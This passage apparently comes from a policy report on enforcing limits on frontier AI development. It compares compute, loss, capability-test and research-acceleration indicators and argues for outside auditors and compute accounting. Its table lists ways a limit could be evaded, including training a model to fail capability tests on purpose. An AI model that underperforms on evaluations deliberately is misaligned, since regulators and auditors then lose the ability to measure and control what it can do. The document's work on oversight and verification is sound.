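| Pretraining loss | During and after pretraining, with forecasts beforehand | Auditors with the base model and private text | Make the model bad at predicting a few tokens | Gains from reinforcement learning |
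| Capability score | After post-training | Outside testers, if they have access to the finished model | Train the model to fail tests | Abilities that nobody tests |
| Research acceleration | After AI has affected the research | Auditors with internal records and staff interviews | Choose a favourable baseline or definition | Dangers unrelated to AI research |

The indicators available earliest are the least closely connected to danger. A compute limit can prevent a training run, but it may block a harmless model and allow a dangerous one. A capability test gives better evidence, but only after the model exists, when someone could steal it or use it inside the company. Research acceleration is closest to what Kaplan wants to prevent, but a company may not discover that it has passed the limit until months later.

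Combining the measures could reduce these problems if each one triggered a different response, which would also avoid the problems of averaging them. For example, a planned run above a certain size might require the company to notify a regulator, a low loss might require extra tests before reinforcement learning, and a failed monitoring test might prevent the company from using the model for research.

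### Why the proposals rely on outside auditors

All of these measures except training compute require access to things that only the developer has, such as base models, training data and unreleased systems. Developers also have a financial reason to report figures within the limits. A company that wants to obey a limit may stop doing so if it suspects that its rivals are cheating, so even honest companies benefit from having someone check everyone's figures.

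Kaplan therefore wants auditors to work inside companies and verify the measurements. Larsen and colleagues say that a loss cap needs a reasonable third party to judge disputes, but Pachocki's proposal does not name one. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to host could do some of this work, but the arrangement is voluntary, so they would have no power to enforce a limit.

Secrecy may be less of an obstacle to enforcing a limit than to informing the public. For example, METR could publish its main conclusions about research acceleration at Anthropic despite the company's redactions. Rival developers mainly need to know whether a company is over the limit, and an auditor can tell them that without revealing how the company trains its models.

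This works best when the answer is a clear number, as with compute or loss. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on acceleration, and better access would not have removed that uncertainty. Kinniment and colleagues describe how research abilities are becoming harder to measure, which will affect auditors as much as developers.

An auditor also has to know that the company has shown it every model. Compute records can help with this even if the limit isn't on compute. If a company's chips could have performed 10²⁷ operations in a quarter and its declared projects account for only 6 × 10²⁶, the auditor can ask what happened to the rest. The gap might be due to idle chips and normal inefficiency, or to an undeclared training run.
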